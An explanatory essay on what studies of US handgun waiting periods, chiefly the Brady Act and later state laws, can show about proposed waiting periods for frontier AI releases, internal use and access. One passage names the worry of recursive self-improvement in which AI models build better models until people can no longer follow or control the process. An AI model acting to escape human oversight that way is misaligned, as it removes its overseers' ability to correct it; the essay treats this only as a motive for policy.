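# Waiting periods for AI releases: what handgun waiting-period studies can and cannot show

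## What is a waiting period, and what could it delay in AI?

A waiting period is a required minimum time between when something is requested or completed and when it may be handed over or used. Several US states require one for gun sales, so the buyer pays and then returns some days later to collect the gun. Everytown's *Waiting Periods*, published by a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, counts 13 such states. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed a waiting period for new AI models. Both kinds of waiting period rest on the idea that making people pause will prevent some harm, but they delay different things for different people.

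### One purchase under the Brady Act

The United States had a national waiting period for handguns from 28 February 1994 to 30 November 1998, which we call the Brady interim period. The *Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act* (1993) required licensed dealers to hold back a handgun for up to five business days while local police checked the buyer. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF), the federal agency that regulates dealers, set out the procedure in *Implementation of Public Law 103–159, Including the Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act* (1995).

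Suppose a woman asks to buy a handgun at a gun shop on a Monday in March 1994, in a state with no background check of its own. She fills in a form with her name, address and date of birth, and declares on it that she is not a felon, not under indictment and not otherwise barred from owning a gun. The dealer checks her photo identification. He then has one day to notify the police chief or sheriff where she lives and send a copy of the form. The waiting period starts with his notice rather than her request, so if he does this on Monday afternoon, it starts on Monday.

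From Tuesday, the police must make a "reasonable effort" to find out whether the law bars her from getting the gun. If they tell the dealer on Wednesday that they have found nothing, he may give it to her that day. If they report a bar, he may not sell it. If they don't reply, he must wait five business days, meaning days when state offices are open, so the weekend doesn't count. Those five days have passed by the following Monday, and she can collect the gun whether or not anyone has checked her record. At the counter she signs a second form repeating her declaration because, as ATF pointed out, a buyer may have been indicted or convicted in the meantime.

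The Act exempted buyers from these requirements if they had a police statement that they needed a gun because of a threat to their life or to someone in their household, or if they had a recent state permit issued after an official check. It also exempted sales in states whose own law already required such a check. This last exemption matters for the research because it meant the Act changed the rules in some states and left others much as they were.

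In June 1997 the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down the requirement that local police carry out the check (Congressional Research Service, 1997). A national instant check replaced the interim procedure in late 1998. A dealer may now hand over a gun as soon as the system clears the buyer, and the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) notes that federal law no longer has a waiting period.

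The Brady wait was therefore in large part a deadline for a background check, and a quick answer from the police ended it. Some state laws make buyers wait even after they pass the check. New Mexico's Waiting Period Act took effect on 15 May 2024, and on that day a retired law enforcement officer named Ortega, who already owned several guns, paid for a handgun and passed the background check at once. He still had to wait seven days, and the dealer confirmed that the law was the only reason. Judge Tymkovich (2025) describes the case in *Ortega v. Lujan Grisham*, an appeals court opinion that found the law probably unconstitutional, partly because it treats every buyer as a possible danger without any individual reason to think so. Supporters of a fixed wait would reply that a dealer cannot tell which buyer is in a crisis. The difference between the two designs affects what a study can show,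 because a law that introduces a check and a wait together may save lives by stopping people who should never own a gun, which would not be evidence that waiting itself helps.

State waits also vary a good deal in length. Illinois sets 72 hours, while Giffords, another campaign group, lists 30 days in Minnesota for certain classes of weapon. California's wait is ten days, according to Everytown, though the state can take up to 30 to finish a background check. (Tymkovich's opinion gives ten days for Minnesota and 30 for California.)

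### What can happen to harm during a wait

The main argument for a fixed wait is the cooling-off effect, in which the wait prevents harm because a short-lived intention passes before the person gets the means. A man who goes to buy a handgun after a violent quarrel on Friday may no longer want to hurt anyone by the time he can collect it the next week.

Whether a waiting period works depends on the harm window, which is how long the danger lasts. A seven-day wait outlasts a suicidal crisis of two days but not one of three weeks.

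When the window is longer than the wait, the delay will probably postpone the harm without preventing it. For example, a buyer who has planned a killing for months collects the gun on the eighth day and commits the crime a week later than he intended.

A person who will not wait may also reach the same end by other means, which is called substitution. He might borrow a gun from a relative or drive to a state that has no wait. Driving to another state seems to matter in practice. *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*, a research summary from ICPSR, a data archive at the University of Michigan, reports that state waits had their largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from the border of a state without one. The AI equivalent is a user who cannot get one developer's model and uses another's.

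### How researchers measure the effect

No one can observe how many people would have died in a state if it had not passed its law. Researchers often address this problem with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that adopt a law with the change over the same period in places that do not. The figures below are invented rates of gun deaths per 100,000 adults.

| | Year before the law | Year after the law | Change |
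|---|---|---|---|
| Northland (adopts a wait) | 10.0 | 8.8 | −1.2 |
| Southland (changes nothing) | 9.0 | 8.5 | −0.5 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −0.7 |

Deaths fell by 1.2 in Northland, but they also fell by 0.5 in Southland, where no law changed, so the estimated effect of the law is the remaining 0.7. Northland's higher starting rate does not matter, but the method assumes that the two states would have moved in parallel without the law. If Northland opened a large suicide-prevention service in the same year, the estimate would include the lives saved by that service as an effect of the waiting period.

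A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate, calculated by a method that would include the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. If the interval around −0.7 ran from −1.5 to 0.1, it would include zero, so the data would be compatible with the law having no effect. An interval from −1.1 to −0.3 would make that hard to believe.

The Brady Act suits this method because of its exemptions. *Homicide and suicide rates* (Ludwig and Cook, 2000) compared 32 states where the Act imposed new requirements with 18 states and the District of Columbia, which already had equivalent laws. It found a clear difference only for firearm suicides among people aged 55 and over. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin later treated the Act's introduction as a natural experiment, in which an outside decision sorts places into groups roughly as an experimenter would, and found a more favourable result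 for homicide.

Yearly death counts can also help distinguish prevention from the other outcomes. If a seven-day wait merely postponed every death by a week, the count would fall by about 2% in the first year, because deaths from the last week of December would move into January, and would then return to its old level. A fall that lasts for years must have another cause. If someone uses another method instead, the suicide drops out of the firearm count but stays in the total. Ludwig and Cook looked at both firearm suicides and total suicides partly for this reason.

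### Three points at which an AI model can wait

A developer spends months training a model. When training ends, the model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and the developer can start to use it, sell access to it or publish it. Proposals for waiting periods mainly concern frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Suppose a developer finishes training one on 1 March.

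A release delay is a wait between a model's completion and its availability to the public. With a 90-day delay, a model completed on 1 March would reach the public on 30 May. The wait starts without anyone requesting access, and it applies to everyone outside the company, both the harmless majority and the few who mean harm. The developer can give chosen outsiders early access, for example companies that want to find and repair flaws in their own software. Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

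An internal-use delay makes a developer's own researchers wait before using its new model, especially to build the next one. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to make ever better models until people can no longer follow or control the process. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists speed limits against this among five principles for legislation. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day delay as an experiment, and Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. Häggström (2026) quotes the exact terms at length in a hostile commentary, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The clock starts when training ends, so in the example the researchers could start using the new model on 15 March. The delay applies only to research meant to make future models more capable. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day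 waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), observe that this research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind, so the company gives up only the new model's advantage over the last one for two weeks.

An access wait delays only the individual user who asks for a high-risk capability of a model that is already out, and it starts with the request. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* comes close to this. Its generally available models may block some security work, such as analysing malicious software or testing whether a flaw can be exploited. A security professional can apply for access with proof of identity and a description of the job, and Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* also reviews each request before it opens access. Both resemble the Brady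 check more than New Mexico's fixed week. Anthropic's seven days are a target for its reviewers, so an applicant approved within an hour would have no cooling-off period.

An access wait also requires someone who can refuse access. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can refuse a user or cut one off later. It loses that control once it publishes an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, so a release delay is the only one of these waits that can keep such a model from the public.

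A company can also delay training. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's main training run to January. This is not a waiting period in the sense used here, because there is no finished model to hold back.

### From one buyer to a whole product

A handgun wait delays one buyer's access to a product that is already on sale, while most AI proposals delay the product itself. The handgun wait starts at about the time the buyer decides to get a gun. The wait in most AI proposals starts when a training run ends, which is unrelated to anyone's state of mind. Only the access wait works like the gun law, and it is the least prominent of the three in the current debate. The question is how much of what researchers have learned from delaying buyers applies to delaying products.

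There seems to be little direct evidence on delays in AI, though it would settle more than any analogy. A search of research preprints from 2025 onward found no study that tested how an AI delay affected actual harm, but it did find two mathematical models, both from July 2026. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats release as a game in which the developer moves first, and then a defender and an attacker race to repair or exploit flaws in software. In its calculations, defenders do better with a head start than when both sides get the AI model on the same day. The researchers took their estimates of each side's speed from a panel of language models, and the attacks averted are outputs of the mathematical model.

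Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only those who can't get a similar capability elsewhere. It may therefore delay a small software team for longer than a well-funded criminal group that can steal the weights or use a foreign model. In Commey's baseline, skilled attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average and defenders after about 1.43. These figures are also assumptions, and the ranking of policies changes with them.

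A difference-in-differences study of a release delay would also be difficult because a developer that holds a model back usually does so everywhere, leaving no unaffected place for comparison. The Brady Act left 18 states largely untouched, and they could serve as the comparison group.

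## Did the five-day federal handgun wait reduce deaths?

The Brady wait probably reduced gun suicides among older Americans, though some of them may have died by another method instead. Its effect on homicide is less clear. Two teams studied the law using national death records. The first found no detectable change in homicide, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule out the drop of about 17% in gun homicides that the second found.

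### Which buyers and states the Act affected

The interim wait covered handguns but not rifles or shotguns. It applied only to sales by licensed dealers, so one private owner could sell to another with no wait. Five business days was the maximum, and a buyer whom the police cleared quickly might have waited only a day. Neither team measured how long buyers waited.

At first the wait also applied to people reclaiming a handgun they had pawned. ATF received 25 objections to this, and Congress exempted these owners in September 1994.

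The 32 states that had to change their procedures in February 1994 included Texas, Ohio and much of the South. The 18 exempt states included California, New York and Illinois, and most of the 18 had passed their laws at least four years earlier. The split is useful to researchers because Congress set the date for everyone. A state that passes its own law may do so after a bad year for homicide, when the rate might have fallen anyway. States were not assigned to the two groups at random, though, since a state was exempt only if it had already chosen to regulate handgun sales more strictly.

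After the Supreme Court's ruling in June 1997, police in 30 of the 32 states kept checking buyers voluntarily, so the ruling disrupted the experiment less than it could have. The exceptions were Ohio and Arkansas.

### The first comparison

Ludwig and Cook, in *Homicide and Suicide Rates Associated With Implementation of the Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act* (2000), began with national death rates from 1985 to 1997. Homicide and suicide had both started to fall before 1994, so the national decline could not show that the Act worked. They then compared the four years before the Act (1990 to 1993) with the first four years under it (1994 to 1997), using this equation for each type of death:

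*Y*ᵢₜ = β₀ + β₁*X*ᵢₜ + β₂*T*ᵢₜ + *d*ᵢ + *g*ₜ + *e*ᵢₜ

*Y* is the death rate in state *i* in year *t*. The constant *d* for each state removes lasting differences between states, and *g* removes changes that affect the whole country in a given year. *X* is a set of measured conditions that might also affect violence: alcohol consumption, poverty, income, the share of people living in cities, the share who are African American, and the mix of ages. *T* is 1 in the 32 states once the Act is in force and 0 otherwise, and *e* is the unexplained remainder. The main result is β₂, the difference-in-differences estimate. A negative β₂ means deaths fell more, or rose less, where the Act changed the rules.

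Ludwig and Cook left out victims under 21 because dealers could not legally sell handguns to people that young, and because juvenile gun homicide rates in the two groups of states were already diverging before the Act. The gap grew from 0.82 per 100,000 in 1985 to 2.27 in 1993, so the method's main assumption, that rates in the two groups would have followed similar trends without the Act, fails for juveniles. Adult rates in the two groups had moved closely together. Ludwig and Cook also looked separately at people aged 55 and over, among whom they expected the largest effect on suicide. The homicide data are grouped by the victim's age because death records do not give the killer's age.

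The estimates below are changes in annual deaths per 100,000 people in the 32 states relative to the others, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Aged 21 and over | Aged 55 and over |
|---|---|---|
| All homicide | −0.34 (−1.58 to 0.91) | −0.09 (−0.61 to 0.44) |
| Gun homicide | −0.12 (−1.12 to 0.88) | 0.05 (−0.16 to 0.25) |
| Non-gun homicide | −0.22 (−0.52 to 0.08) | −0.14 (−0.53 to 0.26) |
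| All suicide | −0.43 (−1.31 to 0.45) | −0.54 (−1.27 to 0.19) |
| Gun suicide | −0.32 (−0.73 to 0.10) | **−0.92 (−1.43 to −0.42)** |
| Non-gun suicide | −0.11 (−0.90 to 0.68) | 0.38 (−0.04 to 0.80) |

Only the figure in bold is statistically significant in the usual sense that its interval excludes zero. It is about 6% of the gun suicide rate for that age group in the exempt states. The share of suicides committed with a gun also fell in this age group, by 2.2 percentage points (0.5 to 3.9). The share of homicides committed with a gun did not change detectably in either age group.

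Luck seems an unlikely explanation for this result, even though testing so many outcomes could make one statistically significant by chance. The estimate is more than three times its standard error (a measure of statistical noise) and appears in the group where Ludwig and Cook expected it. The pattern also held when they dropped 1993 and 1994, when they dropped New York and California, and when they used two other statistical models.

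The number of older people the Act saved is harder to estimate. Gun suicides fell by 0.92 per 100,000 while non-gun suicides rose by 0.38, so if we take both figures at face value, other methods replaced about two-fifths of the gun suicides prevented. Overall suicides fell by 0.54, but the confidence interval includes zero. In *Has the Brady Act been Successful?*, an article for the Charlotte Observer, Ludwig and Cook wrote that their evidence suggested the Act had saved lives by reducing the overall suicide rate among older Americans. In their journal article, they wrote that they did not detect a change in overall suicide. The estimates support the journal article's more cautious wording, although it is more likely than not that the Act saved lives on balance.

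### Why "no significant effect" does not mean "no effect"

In a state with five million adults, the estimate for adult gun homicide, −0.12 per 100,000, would mean six fewer deaths each year. The confidence interval runs from 56 fewer deaths to 44 more. Saving 40 people a year in that state would be a remarkable success, but the study was too imprecise to distinguish an effect of that size from no effect.

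The confidence interval extends about 1.0 on each side of the estimate, so the fall would have had to be about 1.0 per 100,000 adults to be statistically significant with this method. The average state had 5.9 gun homicides per 100,000 adults in the 1990s, which means the Act would have needed to prevent about one in six of them.

The background check alone could not have detectably reduced deaths by turning buyers away. Ludwig and Cook applied the results of a study of Californians who had tried to buy handguns to the 44,000 people refused in the 32 states in 1996. They estimated that the refusals prevented eight homicides in total. State death counts vary far too much from year to year for a change of that size to be detectable.

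Cook made the same point less formally in a talk at a law school. The University of Virginia School of Law's report of the talk is titled *Study Shows Brady Bill Had No Impact on Gun Homicides*, which is a stronger conclusion than the estimates can support. Cook said that the law seemed to have been a failure but also that it might have saved "a couple hundred per year", and both remarks fit the data.

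The wide interval allows for the possibility that the Act saved many lives, but also for an increase in deaths. Cook and Ludwig (2013) wrote in *The Limited Impact of the Brady Act* that their results left room for a small effect that could be "either positive or negative".

### A second look with different states

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, re-examined the Brady interim period to test the findings of their longer study of state laws. They argued that the first comparison had put many states in the wrong group. Some of the 32 states already had their own waiting periods, and others set up a computerised instant check, which satisfied the Act without making buyers wait.

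Their classification differs for 16 states. Three of these appear below, after Texas, which both teams classed in the same way.

| State | Situation | Ludwig and Cook | Luca and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Neither rule before the Act | New wait and new check | New wait and new check |
| Pennsylvania | Already had a two-day wait | New wait and new check | New check only |
| Tennessee | Already had a 15-day wait and a check | New wait and new check | No change |
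| Nevada | Set up an instant check | No change | New check only |

Ludwig and Cook counted 27 states with a new or longer wait. Luca and colleagues removed eight of these, leaving 19. In five of those, the wait lasted for only part of the period. Idaho's, for example, ran from February to May 1994, when the state switched to instant checks.

Using this classification and data from 1990 to 1998, they estimated that a wait reduced gun homicides among adults by 17%, or about 39 deaths a year in an average state. The 95% interval, calculated from the standard error, is about 5% to 27%. They estimated that a wait reduced gun suicides by 6%, or about 17 a year in an average state, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 10%.

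Total deaths matter more than gun deaths if people switch methods. Homicides of all kinds fell by about 14%, with no sign that killers who lacked a gun used something else. Suicides of all kinds fell by about 4%, but the confidence interval just includes zero. Non-gun suicides rose by about 5% in the simplest model, which leaves out background checks and social conditions, but the increase was smaller and statistically uncertain in the fuller models. Luca and colleagues did not report results for people aged 55 and over, so they did not retest the first study's clearest finding.

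### Why one law gave two answers on homicide

The two studies used nearly the same design, and Luca and colleagues copied the first study's list of social and economic controls. The table shows the main differences. Its percentages are proportional changes, estimated with models that use the logarithm of the death rate.

| | Ludwig and Cook | Luca and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| States with a new wait | 27 of the 32 affected states | 19, five of them for part of the period |
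| Years compared | 1990–1997 | 1990–1998 |
| Ages | 21 and over; 55 and over | 21 and over |
| Main outcome | Deaths per 100,000 | Logarithm of deaths per 100,000 |
| Background check | Combined with the wait in the main analysis | Separate variable |
| Controls | Alcohol, poverty, income, cities, race, age | The same |
| Gun homicide, ages 21 and over | −10% (−28% to +12%) | −17% (−27% to −5%) |

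The first study's figure in the last row is an alternative version of its main estimate. The second study's estimate, a fall of 17%, lies well inside its interval. Another version in the first paper, based on counts of deaths, gives a fall of 1%, and its interval extends only to a fall of 14%, which excludes the second study's estimate. Whether the two studies contradict each other therefore depends partly on which of the first study's models one prefers.

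The extra year explains little of the difference between the two studies' results. Luca and colleagues report that their homicide result remains statistically significant when they use only the years in the first study.

The classification of states probably explains more. Suppose a wait cuts gun homicides by 17%, and a researcher classifies 27 states of equal size as having introduced one when only 19 did. The average fall across the 27 would be about 12%, which is harder to distinguish from ordinary variation.

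Even so, reclassifying the states did not by itself produce a clear result. When Luca and colleagues included only the wait in their model, they estimated a fall in gun homicides of about 10%, with a confidence interval from a fall of about 25% to a rise of about 8%. The estimated fall grew to 17% and became statistically significant when they added a separate variable for background checks. This in effect compared states that got a wait and a check with states that got only a check, where gun homicide trends were relatively bad. That may be the right comparison for isolating the wait, but it makes the finding depend on what happened in a fairly small number of states.

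The estimated effect also depends on how much each state counts. Both teams weighted states by population, which is reasonable because a few deaths can sharply raise a small state's homicide rate. When Luca and colleagues weighted every state equally, with all their controls included, the estimated fall in gun homicides shrank from 17% to about 1.5%, and the fall in gun suicides from 6% to 1%. Neither of the smaller estimates was distinguishable from zero. The researchers suggest that waits had larger effects in larger states.

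The result may also have a less favourable explanation. Texas was by far the largest state to have the new wait for the whole period, so it strongly influences the weighted result. If homicide fell quickly there for some other reason, such as a change in policing, the estimated effect of the wait would include part of that fall. Luca and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot control for everything that changed differently from state to state. They also had too few years of data before 1994 to test whether trends already differed between states.

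The Brady evidence therefore points towards fewer gun homicides, but 17% is a fragile figure.

### Separating the wait from the check

In most of the affected states, the wait and the background check took effect on the same day, so a fall in deaths could have come from buyers calming down during the wait, from police rejecting some buyers, or from both.

Ludwig and Cook tried to separate the effect of the wait from that of the background check by splitting their 32 states into two groups. In 27 states, they judged that the Brady Act had brought in both a check and a new or longer wait. In the other five, only the check had changed, because Colorado and Utah had adopted instant checks almost at once and Minnesota, Rhode Island and Washington already had waits of five days or more. Gun suicides among people aged 55 and over fell by 1.03 per 100,000 in the 27 states (confidence interval 0.47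 to 1.58). In the five, they fell by 0.17, with a confidence interval from a fall of 1.09 to a rise of 0.75.

This suggests that the wait accounted for most of the fall, as the two researchers concluded. But the evidence is weaker than the difference between 1.03 and 0.17 implies. The interval for the five states includes a fall of 1.03, so these states may have improved as much as the others. Also, according to the later study by Luca and colleagues, Minnesota, Rhode Island and Washington already had background checks as well as waits. If so, only Colorado and Utah show the effect of a new check alone.

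Luca and colleagues had more states in which to separate the effect of the background check from that of the wait. In their classification, eight states got a new check without a new wait, and four more had both for a time and then kept only an instant check. Using their full model, they find no clear effect of the check on gun homicide or gun suicide, and they attribute the falls in these deaths to the wait.

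No state in the data got a new wait from the Act without also getting a new check. The model therefore estimates the effect of the wait by subtracting the effect of the check, which is correct only if checks worked equally well everywhere. But a local sheriff with five days to search might have found records that an instant computer check would miss, in which case the model would count some of the benefit of the sheriff's search as an effect of waiting. The model also treats waits of any length as the same, so it records no change in Pennsylvania, where the Act lengthened an existing wait.

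Both studies that tried to separate the effects of the wait and the background check found stronger evidence for an effect of the wait. The evidence is fairly good for gun suicide, because the two teams grouped states differently and still reached the same conclusion. For homicide, it comes from the second study alone.

### Private sales and the critics

Lott, Kleck and Marvell, and Wintemute responded to the 2000 study in letters to *JAMA*, the medical journal that had published it, and Ludwig and Cook replied there that December. Lott had already published an estimate, based on the Act's first ten months, that murder fell by a statistically insignificant 2.3% and that rape and aggravated assault each rose by nearly 4%. Ludwig and Cook considered their own estimate better because it used four years of data and left out juveniles, whose homicide rates had been on different paths before the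 Act.

The National Rifle Association, which lobbies against gun control, said the study was further evidence that gun control does not work. In the Charlotte Observer, Cook and Ludwig replied that the Act did not cover private sales, and that these accounted for 30 to 40% of all gun transfers and a larger share of the guns used in crime.

Surveys of prisoners support the second part of that answer. The National Academies' *Interventions Aimed at Illegal Firearm Acquisition* describes one survey of convicted felons in which only 21% had obtained their most recent handgun from a shop. Another 44% had obtained theirs from family or friends, and 26% from street sources such as drug dealers. A five-day wait at gun shops could not have directly affected most of these people.

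Cook and Ludwig later added that the check would have missed many killers even if they had bought from a licensed dealer. Nearly three in five homicide offenders in Illinois in 2001 had no felony conviction in the previous ten years. A wait also applies to buyers with clean records, but it can only matter if the killer buys the gun from a dealer shortly before the crime.

Supporters of gun control complained instead that the comparison might hide a real success. Suppose the Act made it harder to buy guns in Georgia and resell them in New York, an exempt state. Killings might then fall in New York. The method would treat that fall as part of the general trend and subtract it from any improvement in Georgia, so the Act would appear less effective than it was. If the supply of illegal guns shrank more in Georgia than in New York, the Act would appear more effective than it was.

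Some guns certainly moved along such routes. According to the National Academies, in-state dealers had originally sold fewer than half of the crime guns that investigators could trace in 1999 in Boston, New York and Jersey City. But Ludwig and Cook noted that in 26 of the 32 affected states, most crime guns had come from in-state dealers. They concluded that there was no direct evidence of which group of states would have gained more.

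They replied to the gun-control groups that a large hidden effect should have shown up in national figures. Homicide began to fall in 1991, before the Act, and gun and non-gun killings fell at about the same rate. Guns accounted for 65% of homicides in 1991 and 66% in 1997. If a shortage of illegal guns had driven the decline, that share should probably have dropped.

This dispute is also more about the background check than the wait. Someone who buys guns to resell them can plan around a delay of five business days, but a search of his criminal record might stop him.

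## What do studies of state handgun waiting periods find?

State waiting periods probably reduce gun suicides by a few per cent. Most of the more careful estimates lie between 2% and 6%, and most researchers find no clear rise in suicides by other methods. Researchers disagree about homicide, with estimates ranging from no detectable change to a fall of 17%.

The state studies cover more changes in the law than the Brady studies did. Luca and colleagues count 44 states, including the District of Columbia, that had a handgun wait at some point between 1970 and 2014. But 19 of the 44 had one only because of the Brady Act, so much of the evidence here also comes from the federal law. Most of the studies also count a permit requirement as a wait, because a buyer who needs a permit can't take a gun home until the authorities have processed the application.

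### The longest record of homicide and suicide

Luca and colleagues extended their Brady analysis to every change in state waiting periods from 1970 to 2014, using yearly death rates for adults in each state. They estimated that a wait cuts gun homicides by about 17%, or 36 deaths a year in an average state. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the standard error, is about 5% to 28%. Gun suicides fell by 7 to 11%, depending on which other influences the model included.

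The researchers used the homicide figure to calculate that existing waiting periods prevent about 750 gun homicides a year, and that waiting periods in the remaining states would prevent another 910. Those totals assume that waiting periods reduce gun homicides by the same percentage in every state. But the estimated effect shrank when the researchers gave every state equal weight, as had also happened for the Brady years.

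They also found 17% for the Brady period alone, and they treat the match as support for their result. That support is weaker than it looks because the long record includes the Brady years. If something else pushed homicide down in Texas in the mid-1990s, both estimates would include that drop.

A better check is when the fall began. If the law caused it, deaths should hold steady beforehand and drop afterwards. Gun suicides roughly followed this pattern. They were within half a per cent of their expected level in the two years before a law, about 1% below it in the year of adoption and 8% below it a year later. Gun homicides were already 4% below their expected level two years before the law and 7% below it one year before, then 10% below it in the year of adoption and 16% below it a year later. The two early homicide figures are within the range of statistical noise, and Luca and colleagues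 conclude that the effect appears only after adoption. However, the homicide figures would look much the same if the decline had started before the law.

Another check supports the homicide result rather than the suicide result. Luca and colleagues let each state follow its own straight-line trend, to allow for states that were already on different paths. With all their controls included, gun homicides still fell by about 12%. Gun suicides fell by only 1%, which is indistinguishable from zero, and suicides by other methods rose by about 5%, so waiting periods did not reduce total suicides.

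When the researchers included a separate variable for permit systems, waiting periods were still associated with 6 to 8% fewer gun suicides, and permits were associated with a further reduction of 10 to 18%. A permit office can turn people away as well as slow them down, so if a study counts permits as waiting periods, some of the benefit it attributes to delay may come from screening. Missouri's 2007 repeal of its permit law provides evidence about licensing, and only indirectly about waiting. *Association of Changes in Missouri Firearm Laws With Adolescent and Young Adult Suicides by Firearms* reports that young adults' gun suicide rate was 21.8% higher after the repeal, while their rate of suicide by other methods was 8.1% lower.

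### Homicide during the gun rush of 2012 and 2013

Handgun sales jumped across the United States after Barack Obama's re-election in November 2012 and the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School that December. Some people feared new restrictions and others wanted a gun for self-defence. In *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership, and Homicides*, Koenig and Schindler (2019) tested whether this surge had different results in states that made buyers wait.

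Koenig and Schindler's study avoids a problem with the others, in which a legislature may change the law because of what is happening to crime. Nearly all the delay laws in their study were in place before the shock, which came from outside. They found that handgun sales rose less in states with a purchase delay, and that homicide rates there were about 2% lower over the six months, relative to the other states.

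In a 2018 draft, Koenig and Schindler suggest that gun sales lagged in states with purchase delays because the delays put off impulsive buyers. Google searches gave no sign that people in those states had become less interested in buying a gun, so the difference seems to have arisen between wanting a gun and buying one. People who have thought the purchase through should hardly mind coming back two or three days later, so if most buyers were like this, very short delays should barely affect sales. But sales lagged even where the delay was short. Koenig and Schindler also found that the additional killings in states without delays involved guns and often grew out of arguments. The women among the additional victims mostly died at home, which points to domestic violence.

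The 2% is only the extra gap that opened during six unusual months, on top of whatever difference the laws made in ordinary times, so it doesn't contradict the 17%. It is also sensitive to the details of the analysis, since the 2018 draft put it at 3%. The researchers used background checks to count sales, which is an imperfect measure in permit states, where the check usually comes with the permit rather than with each gun.

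The result also involves a different mechanism from the cooling-off effect. A man with no plan to hurt anyone never gets round to buying a gun, so he doesn't have one in the house when he loses his temper months later.

### Smaller effects on suicide

Edwards, Nesson and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun*, found that a purchase delay reduces gun suicides by 2 to 5%. They detected no significant rise in suicides by other means and no significant change in homicide. They used state death rates from 1990 to 2013 and gave every state its own trend from the start. The suicide effect remained in their data after this kind of adjustment, which had removed it in the longer record.

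In an earlier draft, Edwards and colleagues checked their analysis by running it 200 times on invented laws with random starting dates. These laws appeared to have a "significant" effect in 11 or 12% of the runs, close to the 10% expected by chance at the threshold they used. They also looked separately at killings by spouses and partners, where one might expect a delay to matter most, and found no effect. This seems to conflict with Koenig and Schindler's evidence on domestic violence, although a test on so few deaths could easily miss a small effect.

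Oddly, the fall in gun suicides reported in the draft persisted for a while after states repealed their delays. The researchers suggest that buyers or dealers may not have known that the law had changed. Part of the fall may also have had a cause other than the delays.

*Age and Suicide Impulsivity* (Donohue, Cai and Ravi, 2023) suggests that the standard method exaggerates the benefit of waiting periods. Suppose one state adopts a wait in 1990 and another in 1998. The standard method partly compares the second state with the first, which already has a wait. If the effect in the first state is fading by 1998, its deaths start to rise again, and the second state's improvement looks larger than it was. The study avoids this by building a separate ten-year comparison for each change in the law, in which the affected counties are compared only with counties in states whose law stayed the same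 throughout.

Donohue and colleagues found that a delay reduces gun suicides among adults by 3.3%, a result significant only at the 10% level, and has no effect on suicides by other means. The usual statistical method gave 7% on nearly the same data. That method's bias could have gone either way, but here it roughly doubled the estimate, so the 7 to 11% from Luca and colleagues may well be too high.

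Most of the effect came from young adults. Gun suicides fell by 6.1% among people aged 21 to 34, compared with 2.7% among those aged 35 to 54 and 2.4% among those 55 and over. The last two figures are not statistically distinguishable from zero. Estimates for each year of age show the reduction shrinking from about 9% for the youngest adults to zero at around 75.

That is close to the reverse of Ludwig and Cook's result for the Brady Act, in which only people aged 55 and over showed a clear fall, so it is still unclear which age group benefits most. Donohue and colleagues had more years of data and a better method, but they count 29 states as gaining a wait in 1994, ten more than Luca and colleagues do. If the shorter list is right, their estimates mix states that got a wait with states that didn't, which would make the effect look smaller. Their data cover only the most populous quarter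 of counties, which hold about 85% of Americans.

Arnold and Priestley (2025, summarised by ICPSR) used county death records from 1991 to 2019 and adjusted for other state gun laws. They found that waiting periods reduce gun suicides by about 5% and all suicides by about 2%. Guns account for just over half of US suicides, so a 5% fall in gun suicides would reduce the total by about 2.6% if nobody switched to another method. The 2% estimate is consistent with some people switching, but not many.

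The same study found that waits work best at least 50 miles from a state without one. It is less obvious how people nearer the border get round the law. Americans have to buy handguns in their home state, as Koenig and Schindler note, so a dealer across the border could lawfully sell them only a rifle or a shotgun. They could also get guns from private sellers or friends. However they do it, the statewide averages in these studies would understate what a wait could do if the neighbouring states had one too.

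### What happens when a state drops its wait

If waiting prevents deaths, ending the wait should increase them. In June 2015, Wisconsin repealed its 48-hour wait for handguns. The federal instant background check still applied, so the repeal separates the effect of the wait from the effect of the check much better than the Brady Act did.

Dunton, Kohlbeck and colleagues, in *The association between repealing the 48-hour mandatory waiting period on handgun purchases*, compared Wisconsin's suicides in 2012–2014 with those in 2016–2018 and found a significant increase in gun suicides. But they had no comparison state, and suicide had been rising across the country since the mid-2000s, according to a press release from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, so some increase was likely even without the repeal.

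Oliphant's *Effects of Wisconsin's handgun waiting period repeal on suicide rates* compares Wisconsin with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other states chosen to match Wisconsin's record before the repeal. The estimated effect is the gap between the two after the repeal. Oliphant found about 1.1 more handgun suicides per 100,000 people a year, or roughly 65 deaths. Gun suicides of all kinds rose by 6.5%.

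Wisconsin is hard to match. *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* (Powell, 2026) compares it with eight states that kept their waiting periods. Wisconsin had the highest handgun suicide rate of the nine in 73 of the 161 months before the repeal, so no average of the other states' rates could equal it in those months. Its rate was also already rising faster than theirs. Powell therefore built a match for every state, including some matches that use Wisconsin. If Wisconsin's rate helps to predict Iowa's before 2015, and Iowa's rate then falls below the prediction, something probably raised the rate in Wisconsin.

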